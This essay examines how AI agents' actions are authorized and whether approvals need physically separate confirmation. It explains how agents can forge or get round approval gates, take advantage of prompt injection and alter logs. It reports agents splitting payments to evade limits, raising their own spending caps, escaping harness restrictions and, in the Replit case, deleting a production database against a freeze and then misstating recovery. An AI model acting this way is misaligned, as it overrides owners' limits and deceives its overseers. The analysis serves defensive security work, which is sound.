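# Software-only authorization of AI actions and the case for physically separate confirmation

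## What it means to authorize an action, and how AI agents changed the problem

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, payment services or a command line. It runs on a host, which is a computer with its operating system and programs. It acts through credentials, which are passwords, tokens, signing keys and other data whose use a service accepts as permission to act. With the right credentials, an agent can send money, change a server's settings or delete a database without a person doing anything. Authorization is software-only when programs can grant, check and record a permission by themselves.

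One argument against software-only authorization is that it provides weak evidence that a person decided anything. The proposed remedy is physically separate confirmation, in which a person approves an action physically, such as by pressing a button, on hardware that neither the agent nor its host can operate. Judging this argument requires some terms from computer security, most of which are decades older than AI agents.

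### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorization determines what that party may do. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) defined authentication as establishing "the validity of a claimed identity". A clerk who signs in to her company's bank with her own password has authenticated herself, but the bank may still refuse her a transfer because her account lacks permission to make one. A thief who signs in with her password gets the same rights as the clerk.

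Neither check covers whether the person behind the account wanted this particular action. Services could mostly assume so when the person who had signed in was at the keyboard. Agents undermine that assumption because they act with their owner's authority, as Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill observe in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026). In the model set out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an agent may receive its authority from a person, a service or another agent, and may pass subtasks on to further agents. A payment request may therefore be several steps removed from the nearest person when it reaches the bank, and can still pass both checks.

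Programs acted on people's behalf long before AI agents. The 1985 criteria referred to authorized individuals "or processes operating on their behalf" and described the danger of Trojan horses, which the department's glossary defines as useful-looking programs with hidden functions that exploit the legitimate authorizations of whoever runs them. An overnight backup job does the same thing every night, so someone can write down in advance what it may access. An AI agent, however, chooses its next step based on what it has just read. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that the user cannot specify beforehand every permission the task will need, because new sub-goals appear along the way. The user can grant broad permission at the start and accept the risk that the agent will misuse it, or the agent can stop and ask for permission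 as it works.

### The five parts of one payment

Suppose a company tells its agent to pay a supplier's invoice of $4,800. Under the company's rules, payments above $1,000 need a person's approval. The agent reads the invoice and prepares the transfer, and the payment system holds it at an approval gate, where an action waits until a person, or something acting as one, approves it. The finance manager sees a message on her screen and clicks "Approve", and the payment system sends the money.

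That single event has five parts.

| Part | In the invoice payment | Software? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent asks the payment service to send $4,800 to the supplier's account | Yes |
| Decision | The finance manager concludes that the company should pay | No, as long as a person makes it |
| Evidence of the decision | Her click, which reaches the payment service as a message | Yes, from the moment the click becomes a message |
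| Enforcement point | The check that holds a payment above $1,000 until the evidence arrives | Yes |
| Record | The log entry with her name, the amount and the time | Yes |

Only the manager's decision takes place outside the machines, and the payment service never has access to it. The service receives a message in the right format from the right session. Unless some property of the channel separates the two cases, the service cannot distinguish a message that followed the manager's click from one that a program composed. Sometimes no person is involved at all. Kodathala and colleagues note that automated approvers increasingly respond to approval requests, and in those cases every row of the table is software.

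The enforcement point has its own requirements. The Department of Defense built its stricter classes around the "reference monitor", an abstract machine that mediates every access by every program, and required the real mechanism to be tamperproof and small enough for people to analyze and test. The invoice case shows why it must mediate every access. If the agent also holds a credential for the bank's own interface, where nobody has set up the $1,000 rule, it can pay the supplier without passing the gate, however good the gate is.

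The same criteria called for protected audit data so that people could trace actions "to the responsible party". Protecting the log is necessary for that but not sufficient, because a log entry repeats any error in the evidence it is based on. If a program sent the finance manager's approval message, an intact log will still show that the manager approved the payment.

### Four ways to an unwanted payment

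The simplest cause of a harmful action is a mistake, such as when the agent misreads $4,800 as $48,000 or picks the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names. Wang and colleagues list hallucination (when a model confidently makes up something false) and misconfiguration among the causes of harmful agent actions. Their main example of overly broad permissions is the Replit coding agent, which deleted a production database in July 2025. They attribute the deletion to the agent's sandbox (the restricted area where it was supposed to work), whose settings gave it write access to live systems during a development task.

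Prompt injection is the planting of instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, an invoice might contain a line of white text on a white page stating that the supplier's bank details have changed. The user's own wording can make this worse. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which gives the user's authority to whoever wrote the file.

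An agent may also exceed its permission in pursuing its task, without any attacker or misunderstanding. Told to get the $4,800 invoice paid by Friday while the manager is on holiday, it could send five payments of $960, each too small to trigger the gate. Kodathala and colleagues test this kind of splitting with ten payments of $50 toward a total of $500. They scripted a hostile agent to split the payments, so the test checks whether a gate's rules allow splitting, but not how often an agent would try it on its own.

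Finally, an intruder may use the agent. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in 2026 in which researchers deliberately attacked working agents. Someone changed their display name on the chat service Discord to that of an agent's owner and opened a private channel. The agent inferred from the name and tone that this was its owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access. In the terms above, authentication failed first, and the agent then obeyed the person it took to be in charge.

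These causes put different demands on an approval gate. A manager who sees the true amount and the true account number has a fair chance of catching the misread figure or the planted bank details. She can't catch the five payments of $960, because no one shows them to her. An intruder who controls the screen she reads, or the channel she answers through, may be able to make a payment without her approval.

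### The trusted path

Security engineers faced an earlier version of that last problem, called login spoofing. On a shared computer, anyone could leave a program running that drew a perfect copy of the sign-in prompt. When the next user typed a name and password, the program stored both, and the attacker could later sign in with all of that user's rights. Even a careful user could be fooled, because nothing on the screen distinguished the copy from the real prompt.

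The Department of Defense's answer was the trusted path. The department's criteria, known as the Orange Book, were first issued in August 1983 and reissued as a departmental standard in December 1985. Their glossary defines a trusted path as a mechanism through which a person at a terminal communicates directly with the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that enforce the system's security policy. Only the person or the trusted computing base can activate the mechanism, and untrusted software cannot imitate it. More generally, a trusted path is a connection between a person and a trusted component that other software cannot imitate or alter.

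The book graded computer systems in classes, and the lower classes C1, C2 and B1 did not require a trusted path. Class B2 required a trusted path that only the user could start, for the initial login. Class B3 extended this to any occasion that called for a definite connection between user and trusted base, such as a change of security level, and required the path to be "logically isolated and unmistakably distinguishable from other paths". The B3 version is the closer ancestor of an approval gate because it protects decisions that users make in the middle of their work, not just the login.

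Most people have used a trusted path, such as pressing Ctrl-Alt-Delete to sign in to Windows. Ctrl-Alt-Delete is a secure attention key, a key combination that the kernel, the core of the operating system, intercepts before any ordinary program can receive it. A fake sign-in window cannot catch the combination, so pressing it takes the user to the real prompt. Microsoft's *Interactive logon*, the documentation for the setting that controls whether users must press the keys, explains that passwords then travel over a trusted path, and that without this step, malware resembling the standard sign-in window can capture them. Microsoft lets administrators turn off the requirement because some people with physical impairments have trouble pressing three keys at once.

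The protection is real but narrow. It fails if an attacker has altered the kernel, and it relies on users to notice a password prompt that they didn't trigger with a key press. It also never spread far beyond signing in. Desktop operating systems ask for passwords at many other moments, often in windows that give "scant evidence" of a trusted path, according to *Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2012), a study that set out to measure how well web-based imitations of those windows work. Windows has a policy that requires a trusted path for entering credentials. Microsoft's *Asking for clear written documentation...* (2019) describes a customer who demanded written proof that the company no longer recommended this policy. Microsoft replied that it had never recommended it.

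Ctrl-Alt-Delete also works in only one direction, assuring the person that the machine is genuine. An approval gate for a $4,800 payment needs assurance in both directions. The manager must be able to tell that the request on her screen is the real one, and the payment service must be able to verify that the approval came from her.

A Pentagon directive cancelled the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* in October 2002, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still publishes the definition in almost the same words in its *trusted path* glossary entry. Under the corresponding security control, *SC-11 Trusted Path*, an organization may isolate the path "physically" or "logically". Logical isolation means that software and processor features keep other programs out. Physical isolation means separate equipment. A button on a separate device is a form of physical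 isolation, so justifying it requires showing what logical isolation lacks.

Agents have made the untrusted program that draws the window a central problem. Kodathala and colleagues point out that the agent usually controls the chat or terminal in which the approval request appears. The finance manager may be reading about the payment in a window that the agent can write to. This is the same problem as login spoofing, except that the user could be tricked into approving a payment instead of entering a password.

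### How common approval gates are, and the case against them

Approval gates are already common. Kodathala and colleagues, writing in October 2026, cite a count of 15 out of 21 production agent systems, taken from the survey by Wang and colleagues. That survey describes products as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Devin, which all write and run software. None of the 21 systems relied on an AI model alone to judge whether an action was safe. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review from the same month, likewise reports that most production systems have points where a person can step in. Some systems pause before each consequential action, some show the results for review afterwards, and some run freely until a risk signal halts them. The $1,000 rule in the invoice example is of the last kind.

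The figure of 15 may be inexact. Wang and colleagues worked from public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports, so they could have missed features that nobody described publicly, and their itemized table of approval mechanisms appears to name only 13 products. More importantly, users can turn off a product's approval gate. The survey lists modes in Cursor and in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool that skip approvals altogether. The count is therefore a poor measure of how many agent actions a person actually approves, though it is good evidence that developers consider approval necessary.

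The argument against relying on such gates, when everything but the decision is software, comes down to three claims.

1. Software can use the key. If a service accepts a credential or an approval message as permission, any program that can reach that credential or send that message can give the permission.
2. Privileged users can alter the log. A privileged user is a person or program with administrator rights, able to change the files and settings of a system. Where the agent, or an intruder using it, has those rights, the record of who approved what is open to editing.
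3. A physical input is harder to forge. A program can send a message from anywhere, but it cannot press a button on a device it has no means to operate.

The following sections examine each of them. The first two concern weaknesses in current practice, and a reader could accept both and still doubt the third. A button press is evidence of user presence, meaning that someone touched the device, but not of who they were or what they understood. The finance manager can press a physical button to approve an invoice whose bank details an attacker has changed.

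## How software can give the approval in a person's place

Any program that has a copy of a credential can present it. When the agent in the invoice example asks the bank to send $4,800, it attaches a token, and the bank checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and valid for that kind of payment. The request would look the same coming from the finance manager herself, a script running overnight, or an intruder in another country who had copied the token. Banks also check evidence such as the network address and the time of day, which helps against the distant intruder. It helps much less against a program on the manager's own computer, which uses the same address and can run during her working hours.

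Encrypting the connection to the bank does not help, because encryption protects requests only between the user's computer and the bank. Malware in control of that computer can make requests in the user's name without the server detecting it, and the encrypted connection delivers them intact. *vWitness* (2020), a paper on certifying what people do on web pages, observes that researchers have explored the link between the user's computer and the server in depth but have often overlooked the link between the user and her own computer.

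Agents' credentials are often easy to copy. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, describe three ways developers store them. Many developers leave private keys in plain configuration files, which any tool the agent calls can read. Others use a vault, a program that provides secrets on request, but the secret then sits in the memory of the server that requested it. The most careful developers put the key into an isolated container only while the container runs, but a program with enough privileges can still read it from memory. Sambrook and Sovio report that a single email containing injected instructions extracted private keys from OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, in under five minutes.

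### The confused deputy

An attacker does not need a copy of the credential if a program that holds it will use it for him. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the standard account of this problem. Hardy described his story as nearly true, with inessential details changed.

About eleven years earlier, Hardy had seen the problem at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) and name a file to receive its debugging output. To let the compiler save statistics on which language features people used, the engineers gave it special permission to write in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to send its debugging output there. The operating system checked only that the compiler had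 permission to write in that directory, so it let the compiler overwrite the bills.

No one stole a credential, and each check worked as its designers intended. Hardy attributed the loss to the compiler having authority "stemming from two sources". It wrote statistics on the engineers' authority and debugging output on the user's, but it couldn't tell the operating system which it was using. The obvious patches didn't work. Refusing the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files in the directory open to overwriting, and refusing the whole directory would have turned away people with legitimate access to it. Each new exception made the rules longer, and when Hardy last wrote down the conditions for a program to open a file, they contained fourteen logical operators.

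An agent that pays invoices is in the same position as the compiler, because it acts with the company's authority over the bank account and takes the supplier's text as input. The compiler received the user's file name in a slot meant for a file name, whereas a language model receives the manager's instructions and the supplier's invoice as one stream of text and has to infer which parts are instructions.

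Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler declare whose authority it was using, but the engineers soon found applications that needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are objects that each identify a resource and grant the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give. The equivalent for the invoice agent is a permission that comes with the task and works for one supplier's account.

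### Keys that programs can use but not copy

A hardware keystore is a chip or separate device that generates a private key inside itself and never releases it. A program sends in data, and the keystore returns a digital signature, which anyone with the matching public key can verify. Because the key is never in the computer's memory, injected instructions cannot make an agent leak it, but they can still make the agent use it. Sambrook and Sovio describe this as a shift from reading the key to convincing the agent to invoke it. If the keystore doesn't require a button press or other action from a person, it signs whatever arrives through an open session.

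They tested how much the hardware achieves by itself. Agents based on three language models worked on ordinary signing tasks while reading material that contained injected instructions, in a format taken from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of such attacks. In the baseline condition the keystore held the key, and the researchers switched off every software check around it. Injections that tried to get a different file signed succeeded in 22.2% of 72 trials. Injections that tried to get a file signed before the main task succeeded in 5.6% of 36. Together that is 18 successes in 108 trials. (The paper's headline baseline of 18.1% also includes 36 trials of key theft, for which the researchers replaced the keystore with an ordinary key file.)

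These rates are a poor guide to how often agents go wrong in practice. The researchers told the models to follow all instructions, which makes injection easier, and excluded a fourth model that followed only 1 injection in 48. They ran the main tests on a software emulator of a keystore and confirmed on a real chip that the setup carried over. The narrower finding still holds, because a keystore that accepts every request in a valid session cannot reject the wrong one.

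Sambrook and Sovio give a practical example of the same weakness. A developer can set up Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, so that the keystore signs every commit (a saved set of changes). The signing request goes directly from the developer's tools to the device, bypassing all of their software checks. They warn against using one key for both this route and the agent's, because an agent able to run shell commands could then get signatures just by committing code.

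### Prompts and clicks

Software can click an approval prompt meant for a person, so a prompt is not necessarily safer than a stored key. The program behind the prompt receives an event, a short message from the operating system reporting a press at certain coordinates. Operating systems let other programs generate these events so that accessibility software can click for people who cannot use a mouse or touchscreen, and so that engineers can automate product tests. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL* (short for "inalienable human-in-the-loop"), point out that accessibility services on a phone can read the content of any app's window and perform taps, gestures and text entry. Agents that operate phones commonly work through these services, so they routinely click on things.

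An agent could get past many approval gates without imitating a click. In a typical coding agent, the gate is part of the harness, the program that runs the language model and carries out its tool calls. When the model outputs a call to run a risky command, the harness pauses, displays a question, and continues once code on the same machine returns a yes. Breckenridge and colleagues name LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Claude Code as examples. These harnesses use permissions and sandboxes to keep the agent away from its own controls. If those defenses fail, or if the user has granted wide access for convenience, an agent may be able to change the settings that turn the gate on, or to start a second program that supplies the yes while the model is paused.

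Web browsers stay signed in to many services at once, so an agent that operates a browser also has access to its owner's open sessions. A website can add its own check, such as a test to detect automated visitors, but Breckenridge and colleagues report that traditional tests of this kind are increasingly ineffective against agents. They also cite an October 2026 Axios report that some banks, unable to distinguish authorized agents from rogue ones, have begun to block agents or limit them to read-only access.

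A question asked in a chat is weaker still, because anyone who can write in the chat can answer it. Kodathala and colleagues recount two more incidents from *Agents of Chaos*, the study in which an impostor took over an agent by changing a display name. In the first, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the owner. In the second, two agents correctly distrusted a manipulative email, but then tried to verify their owner's identity by asking the owner's Discord account, which might have been compromised.

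Kodathala and colleagues borrow a test from two-factor authentication, where a second factor is valuable only if having the first doesn't help an attacker get the second. For agents, this means that taking over the agent must not be enough to produce the approval. A passkey (a signing key that replaces a password) can pass the test if it is on the user's phone but fails if it is on the machine running the agent, although ordinary security practice would count it as something the user possesses in either case.

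### An audit of ten agent runtimes

Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten agent runtimes, the software developers use to build and run agents, to see what a pause for approval guarantees. They wrote a test program for each of nine runtimes and ran it in an isolated environment, with a simple stand-in for the language model so the results would not depend on a model's behavior. The tenth, OpenClaw, needs a real model to run, so they read its released code instead. They wrote manual test procedures for the proprietary Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor but did not run them, so the audit does not cover some of the best-known products.

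One of their questions was whether an approval is valid only for the action the approver saw. They considered two kinds of interference: a program calling the runtime's documented function for resuming a paused run, and a program with write access to the database where the runtime stores paused runs. A runtime passed if neither could change what happened after the approval. It received a partial mark if it resisted only the first, and failed if the first could change the action. Changes by the approver did not count against the runtime, since approvers are entitled to make them.

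The results have twelve rows for the ten runtimes, because CrewAI and AutoGen each have two ways of involving a person. The researchers could measure this property in eight of the rows.

| Result | Rows | Approval mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 3 | OpenAI Agents SDK; AutoGen's approval function; the Python SDK for the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting agents to tools) |
| Partial | 1 | Google ADK |
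| Fail | 4 | LangGraph; Agno; Pydantic AI; CrewAI's check before tool calls (a low-severity failure) |

The three passes show that software can tie an approval to an action when its developers design it to, but they do not show that a person gave the approval.

The audit found no runtime that produced a signed approval record a third party could verify. This finding rests on the authors' judgment of what the programming interfaces offer, and they keep it separate from the properties they measured. The runtimes store an approval as an unsigned flag in the state of the run, which can be as simple as the value "true". An auditor who later finds that value learns only that some program wrote it, and has to trust every program that could have done so.

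The most important question for the argument against software-only authorization is whether the agent can reach the approval gate, and the audit assumes the answer. Kodathala and colleagues treat any approval function that runs in the agent's own process as reachable by the agent, mark it as failing by construction, and leave it out of their counts. The definition is reasonable because code in one process shares memory. But an agent whose only tool reads a calendar cannot use that shared memory, while one that can run arbitrary code may well be able to. The audit also describes the approval mechanisms as they are documented, without the protections that developers can add. Kodathala and colleagues note that a team can close several of the gaps by resuming paused runs only from a trusted service and making each approval work only once.

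### Why no protocol works through a computer the agent controls

Better engineering could fix many of the faults the audit found. Breckenridge and colleagues asked whether any approval protocol could work if the agent had taken over the person's computer entirely.

The model has a person, a computer that the agent controls, and a remote service such as a bank. The person can communicate with the service only through the computer, so the agent can read, change, block or fabricate any message between them. The service is honest and carries out exactly what it believes the person approved. The agent cannot perform physical acts. At the start, no party knows anything that the others could use to recognize it, such as a password or other shared secret.

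A protocol in this model has two stages. In enrollment, the service obtains a verification string *vk*, which it will use to check approvals. In approval, the service receives a proof *π* for a particular message *m*, such as "pay this supplier $4,800", and computes Verify(*vk*, *m*, *π*), which is 1 if it accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. Breckenridge and colleagues require two properties:

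- Completeness: if all parties follow the protocol, no one interferes and the person approves *m*, the service obtains a proof for which Verify(*vk*, *m*, *π*) = 1.
- Approval-binding: whatever the agent does, if it can produce a proof that the service accepts for *m*, then the person was shown a request for *m* and approved it.

The theorem is that no complete protocol with only these three parties is approval-binding. If the protocol lets a real person approve an action, it also lets the agent approve it without her.

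In the proof, the agent imitates the person. A protocol must specify what the person does at each step, such as what she types in response to a given request, so the agent can write a program that follows those instructions. When the service sends something intended for the finance manager during enrollment, the agent passes it to the program and returns the program's reply as hers. It then starts an approval for the $4,800 payment and has the program say yes. The service communicates only with the computer, which sends the same messages as in an honest run. By completeness, the service accepts the proof of approval in an honest run, so it must accept it here too. The manager has received no request and approved nothing, which violates approval-binding.

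The argument still applies if the service puts a cleverer question on the screen. If it asks the user to choose a password at enrollment, the imitation chooses one and stores it for later. The theorem holds even if the person can carry out any computation. A manager who could do cryptography in her head would be no better off, because her computer has the same information and can perform the same steps.

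The proof depends on the condition about prior secrets. If the manager had collected a printed list of one-time codes at a bank branch before enrolling, the agent could not guess them, and the proof would no longer hold. A plain list would still be weak protection, because the agent could read a code as she typed it and attach it to a different payment. A sheet with a separate code for every possible payment would prevent that, though few people would want to use it. In either case, the secret would reach her by a route the agent did not control. Breckenridge and colleagues count a bank branch as a possible "trusted entity", their term for an honest party outside the agent's control that can communicate with the person and the service. They prove that without prior secrets such an entity is necessary, and that it must meet conditions on its channels and keys. Many existing security devices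 do not meet these conditions.

Breckenridge and colleagues call the impossibility result straightforward, and their argument closely follows earlier work by David Basin and colleagues (2015) on communication between people and servers through compromised computers. The result's importance for policy depends on how realistic the assumption of full control is. Breckenridge and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong, but defend it on the grounds that developers are building agents into all kinds of computing platforms, that agents have escaped sandboxes through configuration errors, and that language models have found and exploited previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers.

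Those are good reasons to plan for an agent with full control, particularly for large payments, but they don't show that agents usually have it. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent in a well-configured container with no access to the browser in which its owner approves payments. It proves that an agent with full control can always forge an approval, but it doesn't cover how often agents gain that control or would misuse it.

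Breckenridge and colleagues tested 10 models with a commercial wallet for agents, and 9 of them raised their own spending limit without a person's approval in at least one of 20 runs.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the Replit agent deleted a production database (the live one that serves an app's users) without any forged approval. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an app with the agent. SaaStr later reported that the deletion came after nine days of work and that the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

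Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent admitted when questioned that it had run unauthorized commands and violated explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. It also told Lemkin, wrongly, that he could not restore the data by rolling back the database. He recovered the data himself. The agent said it had panicked, but since its answer about recovery was wrong, its explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

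The permissions, which Wang and colleagues also blamed, explain more. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides that uses the case, points out that the freeze consisted of words the model could ignore, while a single credential reached both the development and production databases. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, similarly wrote in a public post quoted by Fortune that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database", and that this should never be possible.

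The failure was therefore that the agent's credential gave it too much access. The database received a valid command from a program that was allowed to send it. Lemkin had asked the agent to wait for a person's approval, but no enforcement point required that approval before the command could run. UT Austin's slides also note that no person saw the exact change before it ran. A confirmation button might have prevented the deletion, but only if someone had first configured the database to refuse destructive commands unless the button was pressed. That person could instead have removed the agent's access to the production database, which would have been simpler.

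Replit's main remedy was the simpler one, a software change that reduced what the agent could access. Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, along with better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change live code. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported soon afterwards that the separation was in beta testing and would reach all users automatically within weeks. Replit's documentation now describes a production database for each published app, separate from the development database.

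### The reply from better software

More generally, defenders of software-only authorization can argue that much of the danger comes from credentials that cover too much and last too long, and that software can limit their scope and lifetime. Suppose the payment system gives the invoice agent a token that is good for one payment of up to $4,800, to one supplier's existing account, within the next ten minutes. If a hidden instruction leads the agent to try to pay a different account, the token will not work. Such a token is a modern form of Hardy's capability. The agent may still be confused, but it has much less authority to misuse.

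Sambrook and Sovio's results support this reply. They surrounded the keystore with software checks that limited each session to 15 signatures and 300 seconds and allowed only listed tools. Before the agent read anything from outside, the operator also registered a hash of the document to be signed. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the contents, so a request to sign any other document would fail the comparison. With these checks, attacks succeeded in 0 of 144 trials. In 36 of those, the attacker wanted to steal the key, and the hardware prevented that because there was no key file to read. Software stopped the attacks in the other 108. The checks blocked none of the legitimate tasks that the models attempted.

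The researchers also attacked the session controls directly. They tried to reuse an old connection request, alter an encrypted token, replace the user's recorded instructions and exceed the signature limit, 20 times each, and all 80 attempts failed.

Sandboxes also help. Breckenridge and colleagues accept that software defenses are effective in many deployments, but consider them a relatively weak foundation for security. They cite Anthropic's account of early versions of its model Claude Mythos Preview. These versions repeatedly got around the restrictions in their harness, and once used a tool intended only for editing files to run code of their choosing. A sandbox's reliability thus depends on the capability of the model inside it, which tends to grow with each release.

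A remote gateway goes further by moving the decision off the agent's computer. In the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, the credentials for payments, email and files stay on a separate machine, and the agent has only a session token for making requests. The gateway allows a request, denies it, or holds it for approval. If it holds the request, the agent receives only an identifier. The user sees and approves the request on her phone, and the gateway then carries out the stored request itself. Apart from whatever hardware protects the phone's signing key, all of this is software, and the agent cannot rewrite the policy or respond to the approval request.

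The same researchers also tested a simpler design, in which trusted code displayed the request on the agent's own host, without a second device. In their experiments, adding the second device gave no measurable benefit over this design. This is evidence against treating extra hardware as the main source of protection, but only while the code on the host remains trustworthy. The researchers classify the on-host design as losing its independence from the agent if the host is compromised, which is the situation the impossibility theorem covers.

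Narrow permissions don't cover every case because, as Wang and colleagues noted, a user cannot list every needed permission in advance. For example, an operator who asks an agent to sign whatever needs signing in an inbox has no document to register beforehand. For such cases, Sambrook and Sovio used a second language model to judge whether each request matched the operator's original instruction. The model caught a substituted file with an unrelated name. When the substitute had a plausible name, such as one suggesting a final approved version of the contract, the model approved it in all 60 trials. In another test, with open-ended instructions, it approved all 264 signing requests. The attacks in that test failed only because a fixed rule sent any request without a registered document to a person.

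Narrow credentials reduce how often an agent must ask for approval, but open-ended requests still require a person to answer, and that answer must reach the gate through some channel. In one of Sambrook and Sovio's tests of legitimate tasks, the test program supplied the person's approval automatically. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a real gate must prevent software from giving approval in a person's place.

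A remote gateway can lose its benefit if a person's approval reaches it through the agent's computer. If the finance manager opens the gateway's approval page in a browser that the agent can operate, the agent can click to approve in her place, even though it can't tamper with the gateway itself. Breckenridge and colleagues find this gap in several proposals for authorizing agents through existing login systems, which don't specify how a person's approval gets to the service. If it passes through the agent's computer, the impossibility theorem applies, however well the server is secured.

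The useful distinction is therefore between software in general and software within the agent's reach. Kodathala and colleagues define that reach as everything the agent controls: its own memory, the tools it can call, the places it can read or write (including the chat with its user), its host, and any credential stored there. This boundary is different from the one between software and hardware.

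| Component | Made of | Within the agent's reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment token in a configuration file | Software | Yes, if the agent can read the file |
| Signing chip that needs no press | Hardware | The key is not, but its use is whenever the agent has an open session |
| Approval prompt in the agent's own process | Software | Yes, if the agent can run code there |
| Remote gateway with its approval page open on the agent's computer | Software | The gateway is not, but the click is |
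| The same page open on a separate phone | Mostly software | No, unless the agent can also control the phone |

The answers in the last column can change even if no one alters the gate. For example, if a manager lets the agent operate her phone to book taxis, she also gives it access to the device on which she approves payments.

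## What logs can prove, and who can alter them

When $4,800 has gone to the wrong account, the company will probably check the log to find out whether anyone approved the payment. A log can mislead in three ways. Someone may have changed an entry after the system wrote it, an event may have no entry, or the entries may be complete and accurate but prove less than a reader assumes. For example, an entry may show that a program used the finance manager's key, and the reader may conclude that she made a decision.

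On an ordinary system, a log is usually a file or database table that an administrator can edit. The administrator can also switch off the logging service, or configure it to ignore certain events or discard entries after a day. Signing or encrypting the entries doesn't help if the key is on the same machine, because an administrator can read the memory that holds it. A program with administrator rights can do the same, and a company that asks an agent to maintain its servers may well give it those rights. An agent with an ordinary account usually can't alter the system's logs, but it may be able to edit the log its own harness keeps, since the agent and the harness often run under the same account.

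Cliff Stoll, whose 1989 book describes his pursuit of an intruder in a laboratory's computers, attached a printer to a networked machine so that an attacker who took over the machine could not erase the evidence. Schneier and Kelsey mention Stoll's printer in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, where they explain that cryptography can reveal that someone has deleted log entries, but preventing the deletion requires a medium that nobody can rewrite, such as paper.

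### Chaining the entries together

The simplest cryptographic protection is a hash chain. Each entry gets a hash computed from its own text and the previous hash:

*h*(*i*) = H(*h*(*i*−1), *m*(*i*))

Here *m*(*i*) is the text of entry *i*, H is a public hash function, and *h*(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose a hidden instruction in the invoice made the agent pay an attacker's account ending in 7725 instead of the supplier's account, which ends in 3310. The log has three entries.

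| *i* | Entry *m*(*i*) | Hash *h*(*i*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, agent requests $4,800 to account 7725 | H(*h*(0), *m*(1)) |
| 2 | 09:12, finance manager approves | H(*h*(1), *m*(2)) |
| 3 | 09:13, payment service sends $4,800 | H(*h*(2), *m*(3)) |

An attacker with administrator rights edits the first entry to show account 3310. An auditor who recomputes the first hash from the edited text finds that it doesn't match the stored *h*(1). If the attacker replaces *h*(1) with the new value, the mismatch moves to the second entry, because the system computed *h*(2) from the old *h*(1). Replacing *h*(2) moves the mismatch to the third entry, and replacing *h*(3) removes it. The chain contains no secret, so anyone who controls the whole log can recompute the hashes and make the altered log pass every check.

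A copy of the original *h*(3) kept elsewhere would expose the forgery, since the new chain ends in a different value. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, therefore signs the latest hash periodically or deposits it with a separate trusted service. An attacker can still rewrite entries made since the last deposit without being noticed. If the company made a deposit every midnight, an attacker who rewrote that morning's entries by lunchtime would leave no trace of the originals. *AuthGuard-R* suggests a deposit after every privileged action when the risk is high.

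Another option is to compute the hashes with a secret key, so that an attacker without the key cannot rebuild the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of this on logs of ten agent decisions. The attacks changed a field, deleted an entry, swapped two entries, inserted a random hash, or forged the first entry and adjusted the second to match. Verification caught all 500 attempts, 100 of each kind. The attacker in these trials did not know the key, so the result is little evidence that verification would catch tampering by an administrator who can read the key from the machine.

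### Erasing old keys

In the 1990s, cryptographers including Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, and Schneier and Kelsey, worked out how to protect old entries from an intruder who later gets the key. The method is called forward-secure logging. In a simplified form of Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key, *k*(1). The logging machine uses *k*(1) to compute an authentication tag for the first entry. It then computes the next key from the current one,

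*k*(*i*+1) = H(*k*(*i*)),

and permanently erases the old one. A hash function is easy to compute forwards and, in practice, impossible to reverse. The trusted machine still has *k*(1), so it can derive every later key and check every tag.

Suppose the attacker breaks in just after the manager's approval at 09:12 and finds *k*(3) in memory. Earlier keys are gone and can't be recovered from *k*(3), so the attacker cannot change the account number in the first entry and give it a valid tag. Deleting the entry would leave a gap that the trusted machine will find when it next checks the log. But if the attacker breaks in before *k*(2) is erased, the second entry is exposed as well.

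Entries written after the break-in have no protection. With *k*(3), the attacker can write in a third entry that the money went to account 3310, and the entry's tag will be valid. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker has taken control, because the machine will then log whatever the attacker wants.

How much this helps with an agent depends on when the agent starts misbehaving. An agent that behaves well for a month and then follows a planted instruction can't falsify that month's log entries, even if it has administrator rights on the logging machine. But the entries the company most needs, those about the harmful payment, are written after the agent reads the instruction, so they lack this protection.

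Schneier and Kelsey designed their method for machines that are often offline. They note that if the logging machine always has a reliable and secure connection to the trusted machine, it can send each entry there immediately. Most agents that make payments have such a connection.

### Outside witnesses

If the log is sent elsewhere, whoever keeps it may not be trustworthy. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assumed that the keeper might be dishonest. They had in mind insiders with high-level access who want to hide activities or rewrite history.

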